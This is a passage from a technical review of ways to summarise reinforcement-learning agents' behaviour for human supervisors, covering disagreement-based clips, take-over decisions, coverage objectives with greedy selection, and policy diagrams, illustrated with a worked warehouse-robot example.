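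3. Rewind the simulator to the disagreement and follow the Leader until the next one.
4. After ten games, swap the roles and repeat, because the Leader determines which states come up.
5. Score each pair of paths and show the highest-scoring pairs.

The score depends on where the two paths end. The algorithm first rescales each agent's Q-values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. An agent's value for a state is its highest rescaled Q-value there, and $V(s)$ is the sum of both agents' values. If the Leader is in state $s^L_{+h}$ after $h$ steps and the Disagreer is in $s^D_{+h}$, the importance of the disagreement is

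$$\left|V(s^L_{+h})-V(s^D_{+h})\right|$$

Amitai and Amir compare end states because a disagreement that looks serious at first can have no lasting effect. One driving agent may overtake on the left and another on the right, each rating the other's choice as poor, yet both reach the same place a few seconds later. The table shows the scores for three invented disagreements between driving agents. In each sum, the first number is the Leader's value and the second is the Disagreer's.

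| Disagreement | Leader's end state | Disagreer's end state | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Disagreer brakes too late | 0.9 + 0.8 | 0.3 + 0.4 | 1.0 |
| They overtake on different sides | 0.7 + 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.7 | 0 |
| The Leader speeds up, the Disagreer keeps its distance | 0.9 + 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.9 | 0 |

When each agent assigns a higher value to its own outcome, as in the last row, the values cancel out and the disagreement scores zero. This is a weakness, because someone choosing between a fast car and a cautious one would want to see that moment. The score works best when both agents have the same goal and one is better at achieving it.

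To keep the clips varied, the algorithm allows only one trajectory to begin or end at each state. It also rejects pairs whose paths share the same second-to-last state, and trajectories that overlap too much with one already chosen.

Amitai and Amir tested the method on three agents that played Frogger, with average scores of 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. They showed 74 people either DISAGREEMENTS or HIGHLIGHTS summaries of each pair and asked which agent was better. People who saw DISAGREEMENTS summaries did significantly better on all three pairs. Many who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries rejected the best agent, apparently because one clip showed the frog leaping back and forth between logs, which made the agent look indecisive.

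The second experiment was less conclusive. In it, 45 people judged which of two cars showed more of a given trait. The cars had been trained for different goals, such as speed or distance from other traffic. DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better for one pair of cars, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane. For the other pair, DISAGREEMENTS did somewhat but not significantly worse on one question. Some of its clips showed a car speeding along an empty lane, which made the car seem careless about keeping its distance. DISAGREEMENTS may also have missed some revealing disagreements because of the cancelling problem, since these cars had different goals.

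DISAGREEMENTS needs both policies, both sets of Q-values and a simulator that can be rewound. Its summaries leave out everything the agents do alike, including their shared faults. If both cars brake too late on ice, no clip will show it, so the summary can help someone pick the better car without showing that both are unsafe.

### Deciding whether to accept an update

In the Frogger experiment, DISAGREEMENTS showed both agents on screen together, while HIGHLIGHTS showed them in separate videos. Part of DISAGREEMENTS' advantage may therefore have come from the side-by-side display. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) kept the display the same and varied only the situation. Participants chose between an agent and an updated version of it.

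The agent moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants corrected moves they disagreed with. The system had six policies trained in advance, and from those similar to the current one, it offered the policy that best matched the corrections. Three groups watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw them on the board they had just corrected, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. The researchers analysed data from 280 people, including a control group that saw no comparison and had to accept every update.

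People who saw the board with the largest difference were best at judging which policy was better across 18 boards. Their advantage was greatest when the update had made the agent worse. They then chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the board they had corrected. The 42.0% is worse than guessing, which fits a tendency to assume that one's corrections have helped.

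People were better at judging whether the agent had improved on the corrected board when they saw that board again. When the update was an improvement there, people who saw the same board recognised it 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for those who saw the board with the largest difference. The best clip therefore depended on which of two very similar questions people had to answer. Both groups were about equally satisfied with the explanations.

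The p-values in this study probably overstate the evidence. Some test statistics are too large to have come from one result per person, so the tests must have treated each person's repeated choices as independent. Still, a gap of about 30 percentage points is large.

The selector needs a scoring rule to define what counts as better. It also leaves out ordinary boards, which can mislead viewers. For example, an update that gains 1 point on each of 17 boards and loses 6 on an eighteenth is better by about 0.6 points on average, but viewers would see only the board with the largest difference, where it loses badly. A caption giving the average difference, or a second clip from a typical board, would correct the impression.

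### Deciding when to take over

Someone supervising an agent must repeatedly decide whether to step in. Menkes and colleagues model this by adding four things to a Markov decision process: the agent's policy, the human's policy, a cost $c$ for each take-over, and the number of steps $h$ for which the human stays in control. They adapted the model from *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022), in which an outside observer, such as an uncomfortable car passenger, can end an episode, and the agent learns to allow for this. Menkes and colleagues instead keep the agent fixed and try to improve the human's decisions.

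If the human can take over only once and must decide now, the model implies a simple rule. Taking over pays if

$$V^{\text{take over}}(s)-V^{\text{agent}}(s)>c$$

where the first term is the expected future reward if the human takes control for $h$ steps and then hands it back. If leaving the agent in control is worth 3 and taking over is worth 8, stepping in pays at a cost of 2 but not at a cost of 6. A summary can help with the second term. The first also depends on the viewer's own skill, which clips of the agent can't show.

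To build a summary, Menkes and colleagues record many trajectories and search for the best set of $K$ with a genetic algorithm, which works much like REACT's evolutionary search but combines sets of trajectories instead of starting positions. They propose three scores, all of which use held-out trajectories that are not in the summary:

- The first trains several networks to estimate Q-values from the summary alone and measures how much their estimates vary, relative to networks trained on all the data.
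- The second measures how far the average estimate from the summary is from the average estimate based on all the data.
- The third trains a classifier on the summary to predict the agent's actions, then tests it on the held-out states $\tilde D$.

The third score, the only one they tested on the take-over task, is the average log-probability that the classifier $f$ gives to the agent's real actions:

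$$\frac{1}{|\tilde D|}\sum_{(s,a)\in\tilde D}\log P_f(a\mid s)$$

If the classifier gives the real actions in two states probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 with one summary, that summary scores −0.16. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.2 with another, that summary scores −0.86, so the first summary is better.

None of these scores uses the cost of taking over, the length of the take-over or the human's policy. The third also counts every held-out state equally, so common but inconsequential situations have a large effect on it. Menkes and colleagues illustrated this problem with the empty road. A score that followed their model more closely would give more weight to states where a wrong prediction leads to a much worse decision.

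The user study used a car with an obvious weakness. It drove well in three of four lanes, but in the leftmost lane it only accelerated or only braked. The 160 participants watched a summary of five episodes, chosen to have either a high or a low score. They then saw pairs of paused driving scenes and chose the scene in each pair in which they would take over. People who had seen the high-scoring summary did better on the five questions with a correct answer ($p=0.02$).

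This result is encouraging but limited, because the study did not compare the high-scoring summary with HIGHLIGHTS or with random clips. Participants also had to take over in exactly one scene of each pair, so they could not intervene too often and never had to weigh the drawbacks of doing so. In an earlier pilot, people who saw a collision in a summary tended to associate the agent with collisions and overlook its speed and lane changes, which could lead supervisors to intervene too often in practice.

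Evidence also supports choosing high-stakes moments. Huang and colleagues, who ran the Pong study of critical states, also tested 60 people on two driving agents. The worse agent crashed only slightly more often, once every 640 steps instead of every 700, but failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other could handle. They took the most critical 10% of states from 10,000 steps of each agent's driving, sorted them into ten clusters and showed some participants the most critical state from each cluster. Other participants saw a one-minute recording or ten random states.

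Only the people who had seen critical states took control significantly more often from the worse agent. They also took control less often overall. The analysis combined answers from seven critical situations, so it doesn't show whether the extra interventions came in the situations the worse agent couldn't handle.

This method also needs no information about the supervisor, so whoever prepares the summary should state separately what an intervention costs and how long it lasts.

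### Choosing among policies that balance several goals

An agent with several objectives may have a large set of policies to choose from, each making a different trade-off. Researchers usually keep the Pareto front, which leaves out any policy if another does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. *TREX* examines which behaviours serve each objective, but a user with dozens of policies first needs a way to narrow them down.

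Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Trade-offs*, group the policies and suggest showing one from each group. They describe each policy by its average reward on each objective and by a table of the five most important states that HIGHLIGHTS finds in 50 runs. They then look for groups whose members are similar in both respects.

To judge a grouping, they calculate the silhouette index separately for rewards and for behaviour. For each policy, this is

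$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is its average distance to the other members of its group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group. With $a=1$ and $b=4$, the index is 0.75, which indicates a good fit. An evolutionary algorithm called PAN then produces several groupings, some better for rewards, some better for behaviour and some in between. The user picks a grouping and watches a HIGHLIGHTS video of the most central policy in each group.

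In a driving simulator with 12 policies, grouping by rewards and grouping by behaviour gave very different results. Osika and colleagues also compared PAN with a standard method that groups policies by either rewards or behaviour alone. PAN scored clearly higher in one of four environments (2.45 against 1.75) on a measure of how good and varied the groupings were. The differences in the other three were small, and the standard method was slightly ahead in one of them. This measure does not show whether people choose better policies, and the researchers describe user studies as a critical next step.

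Their description of behaviour has a serious gap, because it records the five states but not the actions taken in them. If two cars reached the same spot behind a lorry and one overtook while the other braked, the method would treat that moment as identical. DISAGREEMENTS is designed to find such moments. Their method also compares the states position by position, so two policies with the same five states in a different order would appear to differ.

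Showing one video per group loses further information. One group contained three fast policies with similar rewards. Two overtook freely, while the third always kept well back from the car in front. A user who watched only the central policy would see one of these driving styles and might assume the whole group shared it.

Some of the same researchers later developed a way to find such cases in *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026). They record 50 trajectories from each policy, embed them using both states and actions, and average the embeddings for each policy. They then order the policies so that each is followed by the remaining policy with the closest rewards. Neighbouring policies with similar rewards but distant embeddings are worth watching. Unlike the 2024 method, this one does not require Q-values.

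Mone and colleagues illustrate the problem with a submarine that can collect treasure on its left or right. Two policies can earn almost the same rewards while going in opposite directions, which would matter if one side were hostile waters. Among 160 policies for a one-legged hopping robot, the method flagged a pair in which one robot lunged forward and the other stayed upright and moved smoothly. For the running robot HalfCheetah, the difference between the selected policies was hard to see. They judged the videos themselves, without a user study.

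Averaging can hide differences here too. A submarine that goes left half the time and right half the time could have much the same embedding as one that goes straight down. The method also can't show whether a difference matters, because that depends on preferences the objectives don't capture. Neither method requires the user's weights for the objectives. Someone who knows those weights could first discard the policies with unacceptable rewards, then use the limited space in the summary to compare the rest.

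The table matches each decision with a criterion for choosing what to show.

| Decision | What to show | Human evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two agents performs better | Disagreements that lead to the most unequal outcomes | Yes, 74 people |
| Which of two agents has a certain trait | The same disagreements | Mixed, 45 people |
| Whether an update is better overall | The situation where the scores differ most | Yes, 280 people in the whole study |
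| Whether an update helped in one situation | That situation | Yes, same study |
| When to take over | High-stakes states of different kinds | Yes, 60 people |
| When to take over | Episodes from which a model can predict the agent's actions | Limited, 160 people; compared only with low-scoring summaries |
| Which of many compromises to adopt | The central policy of each group | None |
| Whether policies with similar rewards differ | Neighbouring policies with the most different behaviour | None |

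## Combining criteria when only a few trajectories can be shown

A supervisor who has to decide when to take over from an agent needs to see dangerous moments, but also enough ordinary ones to judge how unusual the danger is. When only a few clips can be shown, each clip of danger leaves less room for clips of normal behaviour.

An invented example helps compare ways of handling this trade-off. A warehouse robot has 100 recorded episodes, and its summary can contain three clips. Each episode has an importance score, called its stakes, such as the largest gap between Q-values in the episode.

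| Group | Episodes | Stakes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 70 | 1 |
| Detour | 20 | 3 |
| Near miss | 8 | 9 |
| Collision | 2 | 10 |

The three episodes with the highest stakes are the two collisions and a near miss. A viewer shown only these would see nothing of the other 90% of episodes and would learn little from the second collision after seeing the first. Ranking by how common each group is would select three routine episodes. Both rankings score each episode separately, so an episode keeps its full score even if the summary already contains a near copy.

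Amir and colleagues give the example of a rescue robot. A summary based only on importance might repeatedly show the robot escaping from collapses but never show how it deals with fire, poor visibility or scattered victims.

### Adding the scores together

The simplest way to combine two criteria is a weighted sum. Let $F$ be the share of episodes in a clip's group and $S$ its stakes divided by 10. The score of a clip is then

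$$wF+(1-w)S$$

where $w$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on frequency. With $w=0.5$, a collision scores 0.51, a near miss 0.49, a routine episode 0.40 and a detour 0.25, so the summary is the same as with stakes alone. Changing $w$ from 0.56 to 0.57 replaces all three clips with routine episodes. In between, there is a tiny range that gives two collisions and a routine episode.

No value of $w$ puts a detour in the summary, although detours are more common than near misses and have higher stakes than routine episodes. *ParetoChat* (2026) explains that a weighted sum over a limited set of options can miss some good compromises whatever the weights. According to *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), weighted sums tend to favour extreme options when the trade-off has this shape.

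Multiplying the two scores avoids the extremes but still produces repetition. The number of episodes in a group times their stakes is 70 for routine episodes, 60 for detours, 72 for near misses and 20 for collisions, so ranking by this product would fill the summary with three near misses.

### Setting a threshold, then adding variety

Another method discards every clip whose importance falls below a threshold and, from the rest, picks those that differ most from each other. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV combines importance and variety less strictly, by letting a new clip replace only the selected clip it most resembles.

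The second step needs a measure of similarity. Suppose a near miss and a collision have a similarity of 0.8, because the robot turns too late in both. Two episodes in the same group have a similarity of 1, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0. Distance is 1 minus similarity.

A threshold of 9 leaves only near misses and collisions, so at least two of the three clips come from the same group. A threshold of 3 gives a varied summary of a detour, a near miss and a collision, but leaves out the routine episodes that make up 70% of the pool. A threshold of 1 discards nothing, so the variety step picks a routine episode, a detour and either a near miss or a collision, with no reason to prefer either of the last two.

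It is also possible to reward variety without a threshold. *Max-Sum Diversification, Monotone Submodular Functions and Dynamic Updates* (2012) adds the quality of the chosen items to the distances between them, and proves that a simple step-by-step method reaches at least half the best possible total. If quality is the sum of the stakes, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the sum of the distances, the best summaries are:

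| Weight on variety | Best three clips |
|---|---|
| Below 3.75 | Two collisions, near miss |
| 3.75 to 5 | Two collisions, detour |
| 5 to 10 | Collision, near miss, detour |
| Above 10 | Collision, detour, routine |

The recordings do not determine the right value of $\lambda$. The score also does not account for how common each group is, so for any $\lambda$ above 2.5, the best summary would be the same even if half the episodes had ended in collisions.

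### Fixing a quota for each group

Quotas give each group a set number of places. Quotas proportional to frequency would give the groups 2.1, 0.6, 0.24 and 0.06 of the three places, which round to two routine episodes and one detour. This selection represents the robot's usual behaviour fairly but leaves out all its dangerous moments. Equal quotas would need four places, so someone has to decide which group to leave out.

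An even split between frequent and infrequent moments may work better than one clip of each type, even when there is room for every type. In Sequeira and Gervasio's Frogger study, the even split did better on most questions. The study tested only one game, but it gives some reason to prefer a few clear contrasts to a long list of categories.

### Measuring coverage

A coverage objective scores the summary as a whole. It finds the most similar clip in the summary for every episode in the pool, and adds up how well those clips represent the episodes:

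$$f(T)=\sum_{i\in\mathcal{D}} w_i\,\max_{t\in T}\,\mathrm{sim}(i,t)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of episode $i$. Bilmes (2022), in *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, describes the unweighted version, known as the facility location function. The weighted formula is a special case of the one in *Leveraging Sparsity for Efficient Submodular Data Summarization* (2017), which lets each item in the pool receive any non-negative benefit from each chosen item.

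Weighting each episode by its stakes gives the groups total weights of 70, 60, 72 and 20, as in the multiplication above. A summary that represented every episode perfectly would score 222. The greedy method starts with an empty summary and repeatedly adds the clip that raises the score most. The table shows how much a clip from each group would add at each step.

| Clip | First step | Second step | Third step | Fourth step |
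|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Detour | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Near miss | 88 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Collision | 77.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The first step adds a near miss, which raises the score most because it represents the near misses fully and the collisions at 0.8, for a total of 72 + 0.8 × 20 = 88. The second step adds a routine episode and the third adds a detour. The summary scores 218 out of 222 but contains no collision.

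A collision is worth 77.6 to an empty summary and only 4 once a near miss is there. This is an example of diminishing returns. If $S$ is part of a larger summary $R$, and $t$ is a clip in neither, then

$$f(S\cup\{t\})-f(S)\ \ge\ f(R\cup\{t\})-f(R)$$

Mathematicians call functions with this property submodular. It is the reason coverage avoids repetition without a separate rule for variety.

The gains can also help an editor decide how many clips to show. Bilmes notes that the greedy method can run until the score reaches a target, rather than for a fixed number of items. Reaching 70% of the total takes two clips here, and reaching 90% takes three. The fourth clip adds only 4 to the score, but it is the only one that shows a collision, so an editor who stopped at three would leave the collision out.

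### When the greedy method is guaranteed to do well

The greedy method always reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best score possible with the same number of clips, if four conditions hold:

- Adding a clip never lowers the score.
- The score has diminishing returns.
- An empty summary scores zero.
- The number of clips is the only limit.

In Bilmes's proof, adding all $k$ clips of the best summary at any step would close the gap between the current score and the best one. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of those clips would close at least $1/k$ of the gap alone, and the greedy method picks a clip at least as good. After $k$ steps, the remaining gap is at most $(1-1/k)^k$ of the best score. For three clips this is 8/27, so the greedy summary is guaranteed about 70% of the best score. No method that runs in a reasonable time on large pools can guarantee more than 63%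 in general, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

For the robot, the greedy summary is the best one possible. But the greedy method can miss the best summary when an episode partly resembles several groups. Suppose two groups have a total weight of 10 each, and an extra episode with almost no weight has a similarity of 0.6 to both. With two places to fill, the greedy method first picks the extra episode for a gain of 12, then a clip from one of the groups for a gain of 4. Its total is 16, while one clip from each group would have scored 20.

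A penalty for similar clips can break the first condition, because adding a clip may then lower the score. *MiA-Signature* (2026), which selects summaries of text, combines relevance and coverage with a diversity term of this kind, which mainly breaks ties. The guarantee applies only to relevance and coverage. If clips differ in length and the limit is in seconds, the plain greedy method loses its guarantee, though Bilmes describes a version that accounts for how much of the limit each item uses.

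The greedy method may be unnecessary for a small problem. There are only 161,700 ways to choose three of the robot's 100 episodes, and a computer can score them all quickly. With either method, a high score means only that the summary does well by the chosen weights and similarities.

### Reserving a place for failures

Suppose a safety reviewer insists on seeing at least one collision. The best summary is then a collision, a routine episode and a detour, with the collision replacing the near miss. It scores 207.6, only about 5% less than before, because the collision also represents the near misses at 0.8.

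The order in which an algorithm fills the places now matters. *Fairness in Streaming Submodular Maximization* (El Halabi, Mitrović and colleagues, 2020) gives a method called Fair-Greedy for selecting items when each group has a minimum and a maximum number of places. At each step, it takes the item with the largest gain among those that leave enough places to meet the minimums. For the robot, it takes a near miss, then a routine episode, and has to use the last place for a collision. This summary scores 162, which is 22% less than the best one that includes a collision. Fair-Greedy guarantees only half the best score, so a 22% shortfall is well within its guarantee.

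Filling the reserved place first solves the problem in this case, because the greedy method then adds a routine episode and a detour and reaches the full 207.6. In *Improved Algorithms for Fair Matroid Submodular Maximization*, Mahabadi, Sarkar and Tarnawski (2026) note that more complex methods can restore the 63% guarantee when the only limits are the total number of items and the minimums and maximums. They add that if an item can belong to three or more groups, even checking whether any selection meets all the quotas becomes very hard in large problems. An episode could easily be a detour, a near miss and a night shift at once, so it is better to reserve places for one or two categories than for every label in the data.

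The reviewer also has to decide what counts as a failure. If near misses count, the original summary already includes one. One clip in three would show a collision, although only one episode in fifty ends that way, so the caption needs to give the real frequency.

### Which settings are value judgements

The next table shows results when one setting of the coverage objective is changed at a time, with no place in the summary reserved. The greedy method finds the best summary in every row.

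| Change | Clips chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Near miss, routine, detour | 218 of 222 |
| Weight each group by frequency alone | Routine, detour, near miss | 99.6 of 100 |
| Weight each group by stakes alone | Collision, detour, near miss | 22 of 23 |
| Raise the stakes of a collision from 10 to 40 | Collision, routine, detour | 267.6 of 282 |
| A near miss no longer represents collisions | Collision, routine, detour | 207.6 of 222 |
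| Detours and routine episodes have a similarity of 0.95 | Routine, near miss, collision | 219 of 222 |

We can count how often each kind of episode occurs in the pool, but the stakes of a collision are partly a judgement. The collision would replace the near miss only if its stakes exceeded 36, four times those of the near miss. We can't use the robot's Q-values to decide whether a collision is that bad, because they depend on the penalty its designers chose.

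The summary would leave out the collision even if its similarity to a near miss were 0 instead of 0.8. Collisions would be the group with the least weight, and the other three groups would fill the summary.

Letting similarity work in only one direction does change the result. A viewer who sees a collision can guess that the robot sometimes comes close to one, but a viewer who sees a near miss may conclude that the robot always stops in time. If the similarity is 0.8 when a collision represents near misses and 0 when a near miss represents collisions, the greedy method picks a collision first. The guarantee still holds because the formula doesn't require similarity to be the same in both directions.

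This is partly a factual question, since one could show people a near miss and ask whether they think the robot ever collides. But no experiment can settle whether a reviewer should accept a near miss as evidence about collisions. The last row of the table raises a similar question. A measure based on outcomes might treat a detour as almost the same as a routine episode, because the robot arrives safely in both. A manager concerned about delays would want a measure based on routes, which would separate them.

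Amir and colleagues suggest that users or experts in the field adjust the similarity measure. The same people should probably also set the stakes, and do both before seeing which clips result. Otherwise, a developer could adjust the numbers until collisions disappeared from the summary. It would also help to try several reasonable settings and tell the viewer which clips changed.

### Keeping influence separate

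Influence applies to a different set of trajectories from the other terms in the score. Only a training trajectory can influence what the robot learned, so a rollout recorded after training has no influence value. The number of collisions in the training data also doesn't measure how often the trained robot collides. Adding influence to the score would therefore mean inventing whichever value is missing.

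The scores also have different units, since influence may be measured as a change in an estimated value, a single action or a training update. Rescaling both scores to a 0–1 range only hides this problem, because the trajectory with the highest influence in the pool would score 1 even if that influence were negligible.

Mixing the pools would also distort coverage. Suppose the robot learned partly from recordings of 30 collisions by an older robot. Adding these to the 100 rollouts would raise collisions from 2% of the pool to about a quarter, and their total weight from 20 to 320. The greedy method would pick a collision first, and because 30 of the 32 equally good candidates show the older robot, the viewer would probably see a crash that this robot never had.

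Influence can also violate the condition of diminishing returns. When two groups of training trajectories teach the agent the same behaviour, removing the second group after the first has a larger effect than removing the first. A greedy search for the most influential set would find no gain from removing either group alone and could miss both.

In the Frogger study, Sequeira and Gervasio took clips only from the 2,000 test episodes, so that viewers wouldn't mistake exploration during training for a lasting weakness. But they calculated their statistics from the test episodes and 2,000 training episodes combined, so a state could count as frequent partly because the agent visited it often while learning.

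A summary that needs both kinds of trajectory can show them in two labelled parts, each with its own slots and selection method.

| | What the robot does | What it learned from |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Rollouts of the finished policy | Training trajectories |
| Reason for selection | Frequency, stakes and coverage | Influence, by a named measure |
| Caption | How often this happens, and under what starting conditions | Who made the recording, what was removed and what changed |

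The caption in the first part might read "Near miss, seen in 8 of 100 test episodes". The caption in the second might read "Collision by an older robot, from the training data. When retrained without the group of 30 such recordings, the robot no longer brakes at this junction." The editor can also use a clip from the first part to choose one for the second, for example by searching for the training data that most affected the robot's decision just before the near miss.

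The two parts still share the viewer's limited time. If the summary has room for only three trajectories and one is a training trajectory, the best rollouts for the other two places are a near miss and a routine episode. Coverage of the robot's behaviour falls from 218 to 158, and the summary no longer includes any detours. That may be worthwhile for a developer looking for faulty data, but a supervisor would do better with three rollouts.

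## Merging the chosen trajectories into one summary

The main ways to present the chosen trajectories are to play them as clips, merge their states into a diagram, or describe the behaviour in writing. The table applies each option to the warehouse robot, whose 100 recorded episodes were 70 routine trips, 20 detours, 8 near misses and 2 collisions.

| Product | What the viewer gets | What the viewer has to work out |
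|---|---|---|
| Clips | Recordings of a routine trip, a detour and a near miss | What the clips have in common, and how often each kind of event happens |
| Diagram | Boxes such as "approaching the junction", joined by arrows with probabilities | What a real trip looks like |
| Text | "The robot takes the shortest route but sometimes turns late at the junction" | Whether the description is true |

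### Context, order and labels for clips

A clip has to show enough of what came before and after the chosen moment. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) made Pac-Man videos from five chosen states, each shown with the ten states before it and the ten after. Each state covered four frames and the videos ran at 30 frames a second, so each clip lasted 2.8 seconds.

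They put a second of black screen between clips. Without this break, a clip that ends with a ghost closing in on Pac-Man, followed by one that starts with Pac-Man safe, would look like an escape. They also covered the score so that participants couldn't use it to judge the agents. There is usually no reason to hide the score outside an experiment.

The order of the clips can make comparisons easier. Lee and colleagues' result with uncluttered, gradually changing demonstrations suggests showing a routine trip through the junction just before a near miss at the same junction, although it doesn't isolate the effect of order. The viewer can then see what the robot did differently and that the near miss is an exception.

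Labels can show the viewer how common each behaviour is. Screen time is a poor substitute, because a one-minute video that showed each behaviour in proportion to its frequency would spend 42 seconds on routine trips and 1.2 seconds on collisions, which is too short for most people to understand what they are seeing.

A frequency also needs a suitable denominator. Suppose the robot passes the junction in 20 of its 100 episodes, and all the near misses and collisions happen there. "Near miss in 8 of 100 episodes" and "near miss in 8 of 20 trips through the junction" are both accurate. A label can include both, since the first figure helps a manager estimate how many incidents to expect overall and the second is more useful to someone who works beside the junction.

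### Whether highlighting helps

Clips show what an agent did but not what information it used. Huber and colleagues tried to add this with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that contributed most to a decision. They used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the Q-value of an action and works backwards through the neural network, dividing the value among the units that produced it. The shares in every layer add up to the original value:

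$$Q(s,a)=\sum_j R_j$$

In the first layer, $R_j$ is one pixel's share of the Q-value. If an action has a Q-value of 10 and the pixels around a ghost account for 6 of it, the map highlights the ghost strongly.

The study had 133 participants and three Pac-Man agents. One agent learned from the ordinary game score, another learned only from eating power pills, and the third received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. Participants saw either random clips or clips of important and varied moments selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Half of each group saw the clips with green saliency maps.

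In the first task, participants picked the objects that mattered most to each agent, gaining points for correct objects and losing them for wrong ones. In the second, they chose the better of two agents.

| Summary | Average score for objects | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random clips with maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with maps | 2.55 | 71% |

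The choice of clips mattered more than the maps. Compared with random clips, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips without maps raised the object score by 1 point and correct choices of agent by 16 percentage points, and both differences were significant. With maps, they raised the object score by 1.82 points, but the gain in correct choices shrank to 6 percentage points and was not significant. The study used ten sets of random clips but apparently only one HIGHLIGHTS-DIV set per agent, so some of the advantage may come from the particular clips in that set rather than from the method.

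Adding maps to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips made almost no difference in either task. With random clips, the maps seemed to help people choose the better agent ($p=0.062$), but the object score fell by half. Huber and colleagues tested only whether maps improved the scores. Their p-value of 0.965 for the object score implies that a test for harm would have given about 0.04, though nobody had predicted harm.

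People who saw the maps with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips did write somewhat better descriptions of the agents' strategies ($p=0.088$), mainly because more of them noticed that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man. But most participants never mentioned the maps when explaining their answers. In pilot studies, some people mistook widely scattered highlights for a sign of a good agent that considered more information, when the agent had not yet learned which information was important. Anyone who includes saliency maps in a summary should therefore explain how to read them.

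### Diagrams of merged states

A diagram can cover far more of an agent's behaviour than a few clips, because it merges similar states into one box. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced diagrams of this kind called abstracted policy graphs. McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022), in *CAPS*, added written labels and a way to control the size. Their method works as follows:

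1. Record fewer than 500 steps of the agent's behaviour. Ask the user for simple statements that may be true or false in a state, such as "the car is moving right slowly".
2. Group the recorded steps with a decision tree. The tree learns to separate real data from artificial points scattered evenly among them, which leaves the real data in natural clusters. Cutting the tree higher up gives fewer, larger clusters.
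3. Draw a box for each cluster and arrows between the boxes. Each arrow shows an action and how often it led from one box to the other.
4. Label each box with the user's statements that hold in a large enough share of its states.
5. Outline the boxes in which the agent is most certain of its action, as a sign that the choice matters there.

To choose the number of clusters, CAPS looks for the level of the tree with the lowest value of

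$$\zeta(C)+\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}H(\Pi(c))+\alpha|C|$$

The first term measures how badly the arrows predict the agent's value estimates. The second measures how unpredictable the agent's actions are within a box, on average, and the third is a penalty for each box. Suppose the penalty is 0.05 per box. Four boxes with values of 0.5 and 0.6 for the first two terms score 1.3. Eight boxes with 0.3 and 0.5 score 1.2, and sixteen with 0.2 and 0.45 score 1.45. CAPS would draw eight boxes because that gives the lowest score.

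McCalmon and colleagues tested the diagrams on Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to swing back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. Participants saw a picture of the car, found the matching box in a diagram and predicted the car's next action. The study compared CAPS with the diagrams of Topin and Veloso and with an earlier method by Zahavy and colleagues, which illustrates its boxes with pictures.

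| Diagram | Responses | Correct box | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

McCalmon and colleagues highlight a success rate of 80% against 10% for the next best method, but those figures cover only the 20 slowest responses for each diagram. Over all responses the rates are 70% and 16%, still a large difference. Neither of the other diagrams had written labels, so the labels may account for much of the difference. The questions also covered only three hand-picked moments in one simple task.

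*Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning* (Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues, 2024) uses pictures instead of labels. The method trains a network to compress each image of a game into a short list of numbers, then clusters images that are close together in appearance and time. For each cluster, the network turns the median list back into a picture. Viewers can see the pictures on a map of the agent's paths or in a row from first to last. The network is separate from the agent, so the clusters depend on how the screen looks, not on how the agent represents it.

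In a pilot study, nine people with a background in computer science but no expertise in reinforcement learning watched an animation and picked the matching trajectory from six. They did this for five games, with both full animations and abstracted trajectories, and their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. Takagi and colleagues conclude that the two were comparable, but with nine people the study could easily have missed even a large difference. Recognising a recording, as the task required, is also easier than predicting what an agent will do in a new situation. Most participants found the row of pictures useful, but opinions on the map were divided.

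### What merging hides

Sampling discards some information before merging starts. If the warehouse robot's episodes last 100 steps, a sample of 500 steps covers only five episodes. If 2% of episodes include a collision, the sample has less than a 10% chance of containing one. CAPS could draw an accurate diagram of such a sample and still leave out collisions.

The labels then leave out more. Suppose a box merges 100 states from before the junction, and a person is standing in the way in four of them. If a statement has to hold in at least 10% of the states, the label won't mention people. Hayes and Shah used a stricter rule, which included only statements that were true of every state in a group. A single exception could remove a statement, and sometimes no label was left.

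Merging can also create routes that the agent never takes. Suppose ten of the robot's 20 trips through the junction start at the loading bay, where it picks up a heavy load, and ten start at the charging point. All ten trips from the loading bay end in a near miss or collision, and none of the others do. If the diagram has one box for the junction, the arrows from it to near misses and collisions have a combined probability of 50%. A viewer who follows the arrows would conclude that half the trips from each starting point end in an incident. Splitting the junction into two boxes, with and without a load, would fix this, but a penalty on the number of boxes discourages it.

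Takagi and colleagues' method makes pictures from the median of a cluster, so a picture may show an arrangement of objects that never occurred. Showing the recorded frame nearest the median instead would guarantee that the viewer sees something that happened. One participant also said that the omitted frames required a "mental leap".

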